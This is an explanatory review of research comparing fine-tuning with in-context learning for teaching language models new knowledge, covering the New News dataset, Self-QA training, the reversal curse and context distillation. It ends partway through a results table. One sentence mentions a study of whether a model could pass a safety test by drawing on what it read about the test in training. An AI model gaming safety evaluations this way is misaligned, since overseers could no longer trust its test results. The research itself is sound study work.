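# Fine-tuning versus in-context learning for new knowledge, and contextual shadowing

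## New information in the weights and in the prompt: the measured gap

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first phase of training on text, and that knowledge includes nothing newer than the text. Two common ways to give the model newer information are fine-tuning and in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. With in-context learning, the user puts the new information in the prompt, and the weights don't change. A model can usually draw conclusions from a new fact in its prompt, but a model fine-tuned on the same fact often cannot, even when it can repeat the fact.

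Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, measured this gap with a dataset of invented news. They narrowed it by training models on text the models had written about each news item. They also found that placing the news before that text during training almost stopped the learning, an effect they named contextual shadowing. How much these two results mean depends on what the original gap consists of, which the accuracy scores alone do not show.

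### Training and prompting

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. It writes text by choosing a token, appending it and repeating the computation. Training applies the same operation to text that already exists. At each position the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes the cross-entropy loss:

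loss = −log p

With natural logarithms, a p of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The model derives its probabilities from raw scores, one per token, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1. A token therefore changes the weights very little if the model already expects it, and a lot if it is surprising. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) hypothesizes from this property that the hard-to-predict opening words of a response have an outsized effect on fine-tuning. Park and colleagues' explanation of contextual shadowing rests on the same property.

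Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a small new dataset. For a chat model the examples are conversations, and the loss usually covers only the assistant's turns. Because changing every weight of a large model is expensive, many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices to it, so that the model computes with

W + (α/r)·BA

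where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scaling number. Only A and B change. For a square matrix with 5,000 rows and r = 16, that means 160,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

In-context learning involves no loss and no weight update. The news is in the prompt, and the probability of each next token depends on it as on the rest of the prompt. If the news is removed, the model predicts as it did before. The term once had a narrower meaning. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces it to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on the model GPT-3, where it meant inferring a new task from a few examples or an instruction. *Nested Learning* itself uses the term for any learning from a given context. *CL-bench* (2026) uses a separate name, "context learning", for acquiring new knowledge from the prompt. Park and colleagues also study this ability, but call it in-context learning.

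### The New News dataset

New News contains 75 invented items, 15 in each of five domains: mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards and events. Each item has five four-choice questions, for a total of 375. Park and colleagues wanted plausible news with implications beyond what it stated, and they wrote almost all of it by hand after first trying OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. The generated news was mostly too vague to support a question with a definite answer, and the generated questions tended either to make no sense without the news or to give the answer away.

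One mathematics item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y. A question then asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4)·4 = 28. The wrong options are 7, 12 and 24. A model that guesses from the word alone might choose 7, the sum, or 12, the product. The number 28 doesn't appear in the news, so the model has to apply the definition rather than just recite it.

In one item from the leaderboards domain, Andres Patel runs 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, a world record. The question asks who the fastest man over that distance is, and the options include Usain Bolt, the correct answer before the news. Most questions in the dataset include an outdated answer like this, so a model that has not learned the news can score below the 25% expected from random guessing. Other questions need an extra step or two. In one item, Puerto Rico becomes the 51st US state, and a question asks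 for every two-word state name without "New", "North", "South" or "West". The correct answer was only Rhode Island before the news and now includes Puerto Rico.

### The experiment

Park and colleagues used six chat models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Instruct series, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They tested each model without the news, with the news in its prompt, and after what they call naive fine-tuning. This method trains on short conversations in which the user asks about a topic and the assistant replies with the news statement. The wording around the statement varies among a few fixed phrasings, but the statement itself stays the same. Each run trained LoRA adapters with r = 16 on one domain for 3,840 steps of 16 conversations. With 15 items per domain, that comes to 4,096 exposures per item.

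At test time, the model is instructed to write out its reasoning and then a line that starts with "Answer:" and gives a letter. A program searches the response for that string and reads what follows. The model gets each question five times, with the options reshuffled each time because language models tend to favour certain positions. Each domain's score is therefore based on 375 responses to 75 questions. At an accuracy of 50%, 75 independent questions would give a standard error of about six percentage points, but these questions come in groups of five about the same item, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The scores are precise enough to detect a wide gap but not to rank domains that are close together.

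In all five domains, the models with 3B or more parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt and poorly after naive fine-tuning. Park and colleagues call this difference the FT-ICL gap.

The 0.5B and 1.5B models struggled even with the news in front of them. Park and colleagues put this down to an inability to reason about hypothetical situations, which is plausible. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in-context learning from examples first appeared in models of around 100 billion weights, and that the threshold has been shrinking since. But one of the printed responses points to a more mundane problem as well. Asked about a newly discovered glowing flower, with the news in its prompt, the 0.5B model named its choice in an ordinary sentence and left out the "Answer:" line. The grading program would have found no answer there, right or wrong. (It was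 wrong.)

The score with the news in the prompt is also an imperfect ceiling for the larger models. In one news item, Japan Airlines flies the first supersonic passenger jet since the Concorde. When asked which airlines operated the first supersonic passenger jet ever, the 7B model chose Japan Airlines over British Airways and Air France, although the item mentions the Concorde. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, a workshop paper that compares the two methods on artificial networks of facts, likewise reports that in-context performance degrades as the reasoning gets more complex.

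### Missing knowledge or a damaged model

Park and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model at eleven points, from step 0 (no training yet) through steps 48, 96 and 144 to step 3,840, and reported the best score. They picked the best point using the test questions themselves, and the highest of eleven noisy scores tends to overstate a model's true accuracy. This selection favors fine-tuning, so it cannot have produced the gap and probably makes it look smaller. But reporting only the best score hides how the models did at other points in training. For the small models the best checkpoint was often step 0, so the score reported for fine-tuning in those cases came from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. When Park and colleagues looked at the scores after one pass through the data, or after all four, those for naive fine-tuning had almost always fallen to zero.

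Ignorance of the news does not explain a score of zero. A model that guessed blindly would get about 94 of the 375 responses right. The traps lower that figure, but the untrained models don't know the news either, and they still get some questions right. The untrained 7B model, for instance, correctly inferred that few experts would have expected the European Union to dissolve. Training must have taken away something the models had before, and the obvious candidate is the ability to follow the answer format. After training on thousands of short conversations that end in a news statement, a model may reply to everything with something like a news statement, which scores zero even if it recites the right item.

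*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) provides good precedent for this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-weight model, to label pairs of sentences "True" or "False", then gave it unrelated trivia questions along with a worked example. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of its replies were "True" or "False". To see when this happens, they also trained with shuffled labels, which left only the format to learn, and compared the weight updates with those from normal training. The two pointed in almost the same direction at the first step, but their cosine similarity had dropped to about 0.2 by step 400, so the model was learning the format first and the content later. If the same holds for New News, even the checkpoint at step 48, after some 51 exposures per item, may show damage. The parallel is imperfect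 because Wang and colleagues changed all the weights, and by their own account LoRA leaves more of the original model intact.

The five responses that Park and colleagues print from naively fine-tuned models show both kinds of failure. Two lack the "Answer:" line, though one of these describes the content of the correct option. The other three keep the format but are wrong. The 32B model, asked about an AI merge strategy that, according to the news, had been added to the programming tool Git, replied that Git has no such strategy. Five responses are too few to estimate the proportion of each kind of failure, but they show that formatting errors don't explain all the failures.

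A few controls would have separated the two. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes some facts the model already knows in the training set and holds out others for testing. Accuracy on the first group measures adaptation to the task format, while accuracy on the second shows how much existing knowledge the model lost in training. *MedKIT* (2026), an evaluation of medical knowledge updates, reports every result as a change from the same model's score before the update. For a dataset with many trick questions, that score is a better baseline than 25%. Park and colleagues found general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following largely intact on standard tests, but they report those tests only for models trained on self-written questions and answers.

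In most runs of every fine-tuning method, accuracy with the news in the prompt also dropped at some point during training, though it often recovered later. The paper calls this the curse of overexposure. It bears directly on whether fine-tuning damages the model, because the prompt contained the news and missing information therefore can't explain the drop.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) also found a gap, independently of New News, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They compared the probabilities that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave to each candidate answer and took the most probable as its choice, so a missing answer line could not lower the score. One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities in a single direction, from name to description, and the test asks for the name that fits a description. With the training set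 in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this score, because the model always preferred names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence.

The prompt's advantage was smaller on the other datasets. It was moderate for an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, and minimal for questions about categories that the training text had mentioned only once. Park and colleagues reject this way of scoring, arguing that it responds to irrelevant wording and measures how familiar a string is, whereas they want to know whether the model can produce the right reasoning. Their complaint is fair, but the two methods have different weaknesses and both find a gap, so the gap seems real, though its exact size on New News seems unreliable.

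A model may still hold a fact in its weights even when it gives a wrong answer in perfect format. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people only. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, although those facts never reappeared in training. They conclude that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge is erased or hidden.

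Similarly, a model can learn a new fact but fail to retrieve it when the prompt is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on the capitals of fictional countries, using sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". It completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time but never completed the list entry "- Capital of X:" correctly, even after four times as much training. They first trained a second model on five ways of asking about other countries, none of which was the list form. After training on exactly the same sentences about the new capitals, this model completed the list entry correctly 97.7% of the time.

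## Why facts that a model can recall are not used: out-of-context reasoning

Most New News questions require more than recalling a stored fact when it is worded differently. A model may be able to repeat a statement it was trained on, answer a question that rewords the fact, or combine the fact with other knowledge to reach a conclusion that no training text contained. Researchers call this last ability out-of-context reasoning when the fact comes from training and is absent from the prompt.

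Naive fine-tuning trains the model only to repeat the news, while New News tests whether it can answer questions that reword the news or combine it with other knowledge. The question about the fastest man over 100 metres rewords the news about Andres Patel. In another of Park and colleagues' items, the programming library numpy starts to accept "dim" as a second name for the parameter "axis", and the question is what a line of code with dim=0 prints. To get the answer, [4, 6], the model needs both the new name and its older knowledge of how numpy adds up columns. A third item reports an artificial signal from an extraterrestrial civilization, and the question is whether we are alone in the universe. The question shares no keyword with the news, although one answer option mentions Morse code.

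Even in plain recall, confirming a fact and producing it are separate abilities. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When further training replaced an answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. On a New News question, a model in this state could accept both the new and the outdated option.

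### Chatbots, celebrities and a hidden city

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied out-of-context reasoning to find out whether a model could pass a safety test by using what it had read about the test in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They then gave the model a prompt that contained the name Pangolin and a question in English but did not mention German. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved like the right chatbot at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, the score rose to 17%. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine information from two training documents, the best score was 9%. Even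 the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does when an unfamiliar prompt asked for it, so a failure to recall the descriptions does not explain the low scores.

These models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning, but Park and colleagues' models in New News were prompted to reason before answering. A model that first writes "Pangolin answers in German" has put the fact into its own context, and the remaining step is ordinary in-context reasoning. The failures in New News are therefore harder to explain by the difficulty of reasoning without writing it out. Either the news did not come up in the written reasoning, or the fine-tuned model no longer wrote any.

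In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", a very basic inference that it makes easily when "A is B" is in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model, given a description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

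The training loss explains much of this. Training on a sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" and ends with the film she directed teaches the model to predict the film from the name, but no term in the loss trains it to predict the name from the film. Some other training methods give better results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns to fill in blanked-out stretches of text, compared with 0% for Llama, an ordinary left-to-right model. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which made the models far better at reversals.

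The news goes from Patel to the 100-metre record, and the question reverses this by giving the record and asking for the man. But the answer options include Patel's name, so the model can start from the name and recall the news in the trained direction. The reversal curse therefore probably explains less of the gap on New News than it does in tests without answer options in the prompt.

Models can also draw correct conclusions from training data that doesn't contain them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". No training document identified the place as Paris, but the fine-tuned models named the city, its country and its food far more often than a baseline. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could write its definition, and models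 trained on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

Fine-tuning beat putting the same kind of documents in the prompt on all five of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks. They acknowledge that the comparison favoured fine-tuning, because they chose the tasks to demonstrate inference from training data, put at most 200 examples in the prompt against as many as 32,000 in training, and did not let the model reason in writing about the examples in the prompt. They also call this kind of inference unreliable, because the models failed to learn some functions.

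The training loss can explain this success. Each hidden city came with 5,045 training examples. A model that represents City 50337 as Paris can predict the distances in all of them from geography it already knows, while a model that memorizes has to learn each distance separately. Inferring the city's identity therefore directly lowers the loss. With a single news statement, the model can bring the loss close to zero by reciting the statement, so training does not push it to infer the consequences.

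*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) repeats the city and function tasks on checkpoints from different points in pretraining and finds that the ability to name the hidden city or function varies between them. The paper conjectures that the internal representations needed for the inference can suddenly break or recover. A single success or failure may therefore depend on when pretraining stopped.

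### The same data in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on matched data, using invented facts that pretraining could not have covered. In-context learning won by the widest margin on one-way descriptions of celebrities, taken from the reversal-curse study. A simpler reversal test used 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different opening phrases. The model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning's advantage was smaller on this test, perhaps because nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered accuracy when the data was in the prompt.

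The syllogism test gave the model 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model then scored six possible statements about troff and yomp, of which "All troff are yomp" is correct. Fine-tuning on the premises beat chance, but putting them in the prompt worked much better. Some of the fine-tuned model's success may come from word association rather than logic, because "All X include Z" is a likely continuation of "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z". This shortcut stops working when "some" replaces "all".

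The largest dataset covers 110 real categories of animals and objects, with nonsense names for everything and the facts spread over 2,200 short articles. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did produce some reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that nearby facts help. For example, a text that says birds include eagles may also say that eagles have wings, which gives the model another way to connect eagles to birds. A news statement repeated in fixed phrasings has no such facts around it.

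They then used prompting to improve the training data. In the local version, a language model rewrites each training sentence separately, guided by examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, the model sees the entire training set in its prompt and writes out what follows from one document when combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these additions raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to the near-perfect score achieved by prompting. On the animal hierarchy, it often scored higher than prompting and even improved answers to reworded questions about trained facts. The global version generally did better than the local one on that dataset.

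The added sentences contain no information that was missing from the original data, so missing information cannot have caused the original failure. But they do not show that the model has learned to reverse facts, because the reversed sentences in the training set state the tested answers outright. The model still makes the inference in a prompt, but does so before training, and how far the method helps depends on which consequences the model happens to write down.

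Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and their result did not hold in every case. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, plain fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on some parts of the hierarchy, including syllogisms. The additions to the training data helped this model too.

### Facts in the wrong layers

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database, and the models knew at most about 6% of these facts before being trained on them. In one example, the training questions establish that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test asks for the drug that targets the proteins embryos express. Both facts are new to the model, which makes the task harder than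 a typical New News question, where half of the needed knowledge comes from pretraining.

Dai and colleagues trained models of 1 to 8 billion weights on up to 10,000 facts. Recall was between 0.98 and 1.00, but accuracy on chained questions was between 0.08 and 0.18 in runs with at least 100 facts. With ten facts, the model answered two of the five chained questions correctly. Training a separate model for each question, on only the facts that question required, raised accuracy to between 0.30 and 0.33 with LoRA, and to about 0.6 for two Qwen models when all the weights were trained.

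Results were much better on questions that asked which protein carries both of two drugs, where models fine-tuned on 1,000 biomedical facts scored between 0.77 and 0.87. Models can usually answer these questions by recall, without combining two facts, because the correct protein is already the trained answer for each drug.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector that represents the token in its context. To answer the embryo question in a single pass, the model has to identify IGFBP3 in an early enough layer for later layers to look up the drug. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores new facts mostly in early or very late layers, where direct recall can use them, while multi-step reasoning relies on the middle layers. In their explanation, once the model can recall a fact, the correct answer has a probability near 1 and the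 loss is almost zero, so training stops before the fact spreads to the layers that reasoning uses.

They tested this with a procedure they call self-patching. They ran the model on a chained question, copied the vector for "embryo" from one layer, and inserted it at another layer in a second run of the same question. This adds no information from outside the model. The 7B Qwen model's accuracy on chained biomedical questions rose from 0.124 to 0.504, compared with only 0.194 when the inserted vector came from an unrelated question. Across all six models and both databases, self-patching raised accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The most effective moves were from an early or late layer into a middle one.

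The comparison is uneven because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs. The unrelated vector was tried only once per layer. Dai and colleagues treat the patched scores as an upper bound.

The second test avoids this problem by fixing the pair of layers in advance. It adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that pulls the entity's vector halfway up the model towards its vector three-quarters of the way up. Without any patching at test time, accuracy on chained questions rose from 0.096 to 0.187 for the 3B Qwen model and from 0.132 to 0.157 for the 3B Llama model. Applying the same term to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, which supports the idea that the location of the fact matters. Still, both models got more than four in five questions wrong. In pilot runs, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18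 helped about as much as pulling layer 18 towards layer 11, so the direction may matter less than the hypothesis implies.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers independent support. Its models answered two-step questions only when the second step followed patterns from training, even though they knew each fact separately. An architecture that sends the data through the same layers repeatedly made the two-step answers robust. This fits the layer account, because a fact stored in a layer too early to be used on the first pass is available on the next.

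Writing out the steps also gets around the problem to some extent. When Dai and colleagues asked for two written reasoning steps, the 7B Qwen model's score on chained questions rose from 0.124 to 0.390. But the same instruction cut its score on the questions about shared proteins from 0.774 to 0.398. The grading counted any response without an "Answer:" label as wrong, so some of that loss may again be due to format.

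### When fine-tuning does as well or better

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite result from Lampinen and colleagues. They gave 18 open models strings of symbols built by the rules of an artificial grammar, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. They then scored how reliably each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After several hundred examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99, and fine-tuning usually scored higher than in-context learning with the same number of examples. On grammars with some of the rules changed, the two methods performed equally well, and both did well only on the variant closest to the original.

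In this task every training string obeys the same grammar, and the main test consists of more such strings. As with City 50337, learning the underlying rule lowers the training loss. The tie on altered grammars is harder to reconcile with the FT-ICL gap, because New News questions also differ from the training text. But altered grammars test whether a model can handle rules it never saw, whereas news questions test whether it can work out the consequences of a fact it did see. Ghosh and colleagues also criticize some earlier comparisons for stopping fine-tuning too soon, sometimes after one pass through the data. That criticism doesn't apply to Park and colleagues, who showed each item thousands of times.

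Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, reject the common view that fine-tuning can teach style but not knowledge. They began with two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro that seem to confirm it. In the first, they fine-tuned Gemini on ten tones of writing, and a second model matched its responses to the right tone 96.3% of the time. In the second, they fine-tuned Gemini on Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, and it answered 11% of questions about them correctly. The two experiments differ in many ways, so Zhao and colleagues ran about 4,000 more to separate the causes.

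It made little difference whether the facts concerned a real entity or a persona for the model to adopt. Numerical facts were harder to learn than categorical ones, and accuracy fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even with proportionally more training data. The format of the data mattered a great deal. Training on questions and answers worked better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. Models also did better when the test resembled the training examples.

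Fine-tuned models still did relatively poorly on questions that required using a fact in a longer argument, even though Zhao and colleagues kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five with the facts in its prompt. Training on worked examples of such arguments helped most on these questions, but it made the model worse at answering direct questions about the same facts. The features that Zhao and colleagues identify therefore explain much of the difficulty with recall and rewording, but less of the difficulty with combining facts.

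The conflicting results are compatible when we consider what the training loss rewards. Fine-tuning can match or beat in-context learning when many varied examples depend on one hidden rule, or when the training data already has the form of the test. In-context learning does worse when the model is small or has to extract a pattern from hundreds of examples without written reasoning. Naive fine-tuning on New News meets neither of the conditions that favour fine-tuning, since it repeats one statement and the test requires something else. Each run covers only 15 news items, so the amount of new material is an unlikely cause of the gap.

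## Training on self-generated paraphrases, implications and questions

System-2 fine-tuning (Sys2-FT) trains the model on varied text it has written about the news, instead of on the repeated news statement. Park and colleagues thus train the model's weights on what it can work out from its prompt. The method is inspired by the way people rehearse and explain new material to themselves, and "System 2" is a psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking.

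### How the method works

Park and colleagues put a news item in the model's prompt and ask for a piece of text about it, which they call a replay element. They then build a new conversation without that prompt, in which the user asks about the topic and the assistant replies with the replay element. They fine-tune the model on many such conversations, computing the loss only on the assistant's words.

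The experiments used three kinds of replay element. In the paraphrase protocol, the model rewords the news, and the user then asks nine more times for a version in a different style. The earlier versions stay in the prompt so that the model can more easily avoid repeating them. The implication protocol uses the same ten-turn conversation but asks for a paragraph about what follows from the news. These paragraphs can be vague. For example, one news item defines the "logdiff" of x and y as log(|x − y| + 1), and the 7B model's paragraph about it lists uses in machine learning, statistics and finance without calculating any values.

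The third protocol, Self-QA, uses two separate conversations. In the first, the model has the news in its prompt and writes ten questions, one per turn, that test whether someone knows it. In the second, the prompt contains the news and one of these questions, and the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer as if it had already known the news. For the addiplication item, the first conversation might produce "What is the addiplication of 2 and 5?" In the second, the definition (x + y)·y is in the prompt, so the model can substitute the numbers to get (2 + 5)·5 = 35.

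The training example contains only the question and this worked answer. As with City 50337, learning one underlying fact, here the definition, lowers the loss on many examples at once.

Each news item gets 1,024 training conversations, or 15,360 per domain, and the model trains on them four times. Naive fine-tuning uses the same number of conversations, but they are much shorter than worked answers or paragraphs of implications, so it trains on less text.

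Some of the generated data is faulty. One question is about the weight of the Feathered Goliath, an invented bird, but the answer is that the news includes only its height. Another is about the score in Canada's first World Cup victory, but the answer is jumbled text about the country's capital, flag and currency.

### Results on New News

Sys2-FT did better than naive fine-tuning across domains and model sizes. Self-QA was consistently the strongest protocol, while paraphrases helped little. In mathematics and coding, the larger Qwen models trained with Self-QA came close to the accuracy they reached with the news in their prompts, but a clear gap remained in the other three domains.

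Park and colleagues conclude that quantitative domains gain the most from the method. But in their own test of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Self-QA matched or beat the prompt in discoveries and events, so the ranking of domains may depend on the model. It also depends on the baseline, since the prompt is easier to match when a model uses it poorly.

The printed responses suggest that Self-QA may teach a model to begin by writing the relevant news into its own response. One news item defines the "fs-sum" of x and y as x² + y. Asked for the fs-sum of 5 and 3, a 3B model trained with Self-QA wrote out the definition, substituted the numbers and chose 28. A 7B model, asked why all South Pole research stations are closed, cited "the news provided" and gave an asteroid impact as the cause, although its prompt contained no news. The training answers refer to the news in the same way, because the model wrote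 them with the news in its prompt. Writing out the news first would avoid the difficulty that Dai and colleagues found with chaining facts inside the network. Testing the models without written reasoning would show how much of the gain depends on it.

Larger models gained more from Self-QA, which could mean they write better training data or learn more from it. To separate the two, Park and colleagues trained each of the six Qwen models on the data written by each of the six, and averaged accuracy across mathematics and coding. Success required both a good enough writer and a good enough learner, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. A strong model trained on a weaker model's data could still outperform the weaker model, so a model doesn't have to write its own training text.

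They also plotted accuracy in mathematics against the computation used for fine-tuning. Models with 3B or more parameters reached similar accuracy for the same amount of computation. Each training token takes more computation in a larger model, so the larger models needed fewer examples. The 0.5B and 1.5B models fell short of that accuracy even with as much computation as the 14B run. Park and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of a scaling law. But each model trained on its own questions and answers, so better data may explain some of the larger models' apparent efficiency.

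To check for side effects, they ran three standard tests on the 7B and 14B models: MMLU-Pro for broad knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. Scores held up after Self-QA training, apart from a slight drop on GSM8K after training on discoveries. They also trained the 7B model on one domain, merged the LoRA adapter into the weights, and then trained the merged model on a second domain. Accuracy on the first domain fell relatively little after the second round of training.

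### Format, overlap and amount of training

Self-QA may outperform the other two protocols simply because its training data resembles the test. Both use a question followed by reasoning and an answer, whereas the other two protocols train on replies to requests such as "Tell me more about" a topic. If naive fine-tuning damages a model's ability to answer questions in the required form, practice at answering questions would help preserve that ability, whatever the questions were about.

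The generated questions also overlap with the test questions in content. Park and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, to measure the cosine similarity between generated and test questions about the same news. The two sets were highly similar, though not word for word. How much this matters depends on the domain. The answer to a generated question about who holds the 100-metre record reveals the tested answer, whereas the answer to one about the addiplication of 2 and 5 doesn't reveal that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28, even though the two questions are very close. Overlap should therefore help most in domains like leaderboards and events, but the Qwen models gained most in mathematics and coding. Overlap is a more plausible explanation for Llama's results on events.

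A control for format would have to compare two versions of the data with the same question-and-answer layout, use of written reasoning, number of examples and number of tokens covered by the loss. The answers could only restate the news in one version and draw conclusions from it in the other. If models trained on the two versions did equally well, the layout would explain Self-QA's advantage better than the added conclusions. The control would also have to remove generated questions that give away a test answer.

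Later work shows that such a control is feasible and that the amount of training needs to be taken into account. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) compares training on questions and answers with training on raw text and on continuations of the text, using the same procedure for each document. In *SPA* (2026), a model trained on five generated samples per Wikipedia passage answered 58.2% of questions correctly, and did better with 27 samples. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) extended training on questions and answers to between 11 and 21 passes, to match the token budget of a longer method. This raised accuracy by more than four points on one collection of documents, but on another it made no real change to one model's accuracy and lowered the other's by 2.9 points. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses overlap in wording by having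 another model rewrite both the questions and the answers of a news test. This rules out verbatim memorization, but a reworded question can still test only recall.

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, compared training formats. They wrote 126 short facts about events of 2024 and turned each one into a question with its answer, a sentence with a blank to fill, a French sentence to translate into English, and a text to convert to JSON, a structured data format. After training on one format, the models answered new questions about the facts. They got 48% right after question answering, 32% after filling in blanks, 20% after JSON conversion and 17% after translation, although the five models in the main comparison actually average 53% for question answering. Most models scored between 5% and 10% before training.

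Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to depth of comprehension, since a model can translate a sentence without understanding much of it. But their test has the same problem as New News. It consists of questions, mostly reworded from the question-answering data, so the models trained on that data had practised the test. The formats also differ in where the fact appears. A French sentence in the prompt already contains the fact, which makes the English translation easy to predict and leaves little loss to learn from. In question answering, the key information is only in the answer. Filling in blanks is an intermediate case, because the prompt contains everything except the key information, and its score is also between those of the other two formats.

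Question answering has a much smaller advantage on questions that apply a fact in a broader context. The models trained on it scored between 21% and 30% on these questions, with an average of 24%, compared with 12% after translation. Question-and-answer data also had an advantage on Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab's fill-in-the-blank tests, which is some evidence that the format helps for reasons beyond familiarity with the test. Still, Self-QA's advantage on New News probably comes partly from the form of its data, and no published control measures how large that part is.

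### Changing the training target

Sys2-FT is a form of context distillation, which trains a model without some context to answer as it does with that context. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, gave the method its general form, although Askell and colleagues had already distilled a fixed prompt in 2021. The method starts with two copies of one model. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and its prompt contains the task input x together with instructions, examples or other help. The student's prompt contains x and little else. The teacher writes some reasoning and an answer, which together make up y. A function f strips out the reasoning, and training adjusts the student's weights to increase

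log P_student(f(y) | x)

On ten language tasks, a student that saw only the input scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after, measured by word overlap with reference answers. The teacher, which had the instructions in its prompt, scored 43.4.

In Self-QA, x is the question, the teacher's extra context is the news, and the reasoning stays in the answer. The training target is also simpler. Park and colleagues train on the tokens that the teacher happened to choose, while Snell and colleagues also use the probabilities it gave to other tokens. They minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities P and the student's probabilities Q at each position:

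KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v))

The sum runs over the tokens v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) uses this kind of target with generated questions and answers. It cites earlier work by Eyuboglu and colleagues in which training on such targets taught new knowledge better than next-token prediction. Self-QA might therefore improve with this target, even if its questions stayed the same.

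*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses no generated text. Its method, DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), picks a sentence from a document. The teacher has all the preceding sentences in its prompt and the student has none of them, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the words of that sentence. If an article opens by naming a new mayor, for example, the teacher will assign that name a high probability further down, and the student has to learn to do the same without the opening.

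They tested DiSC on 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what models already know, with multiple-choice questions about them. Because fine-tuning can trade old abilities for new knowledge, they also compared the best runs that lost no more than about five points on each of three tests of general ability. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the New News experiments, were as follows, in percent:

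| Training | Questions about the news | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning with the model's own rephrasings | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 |
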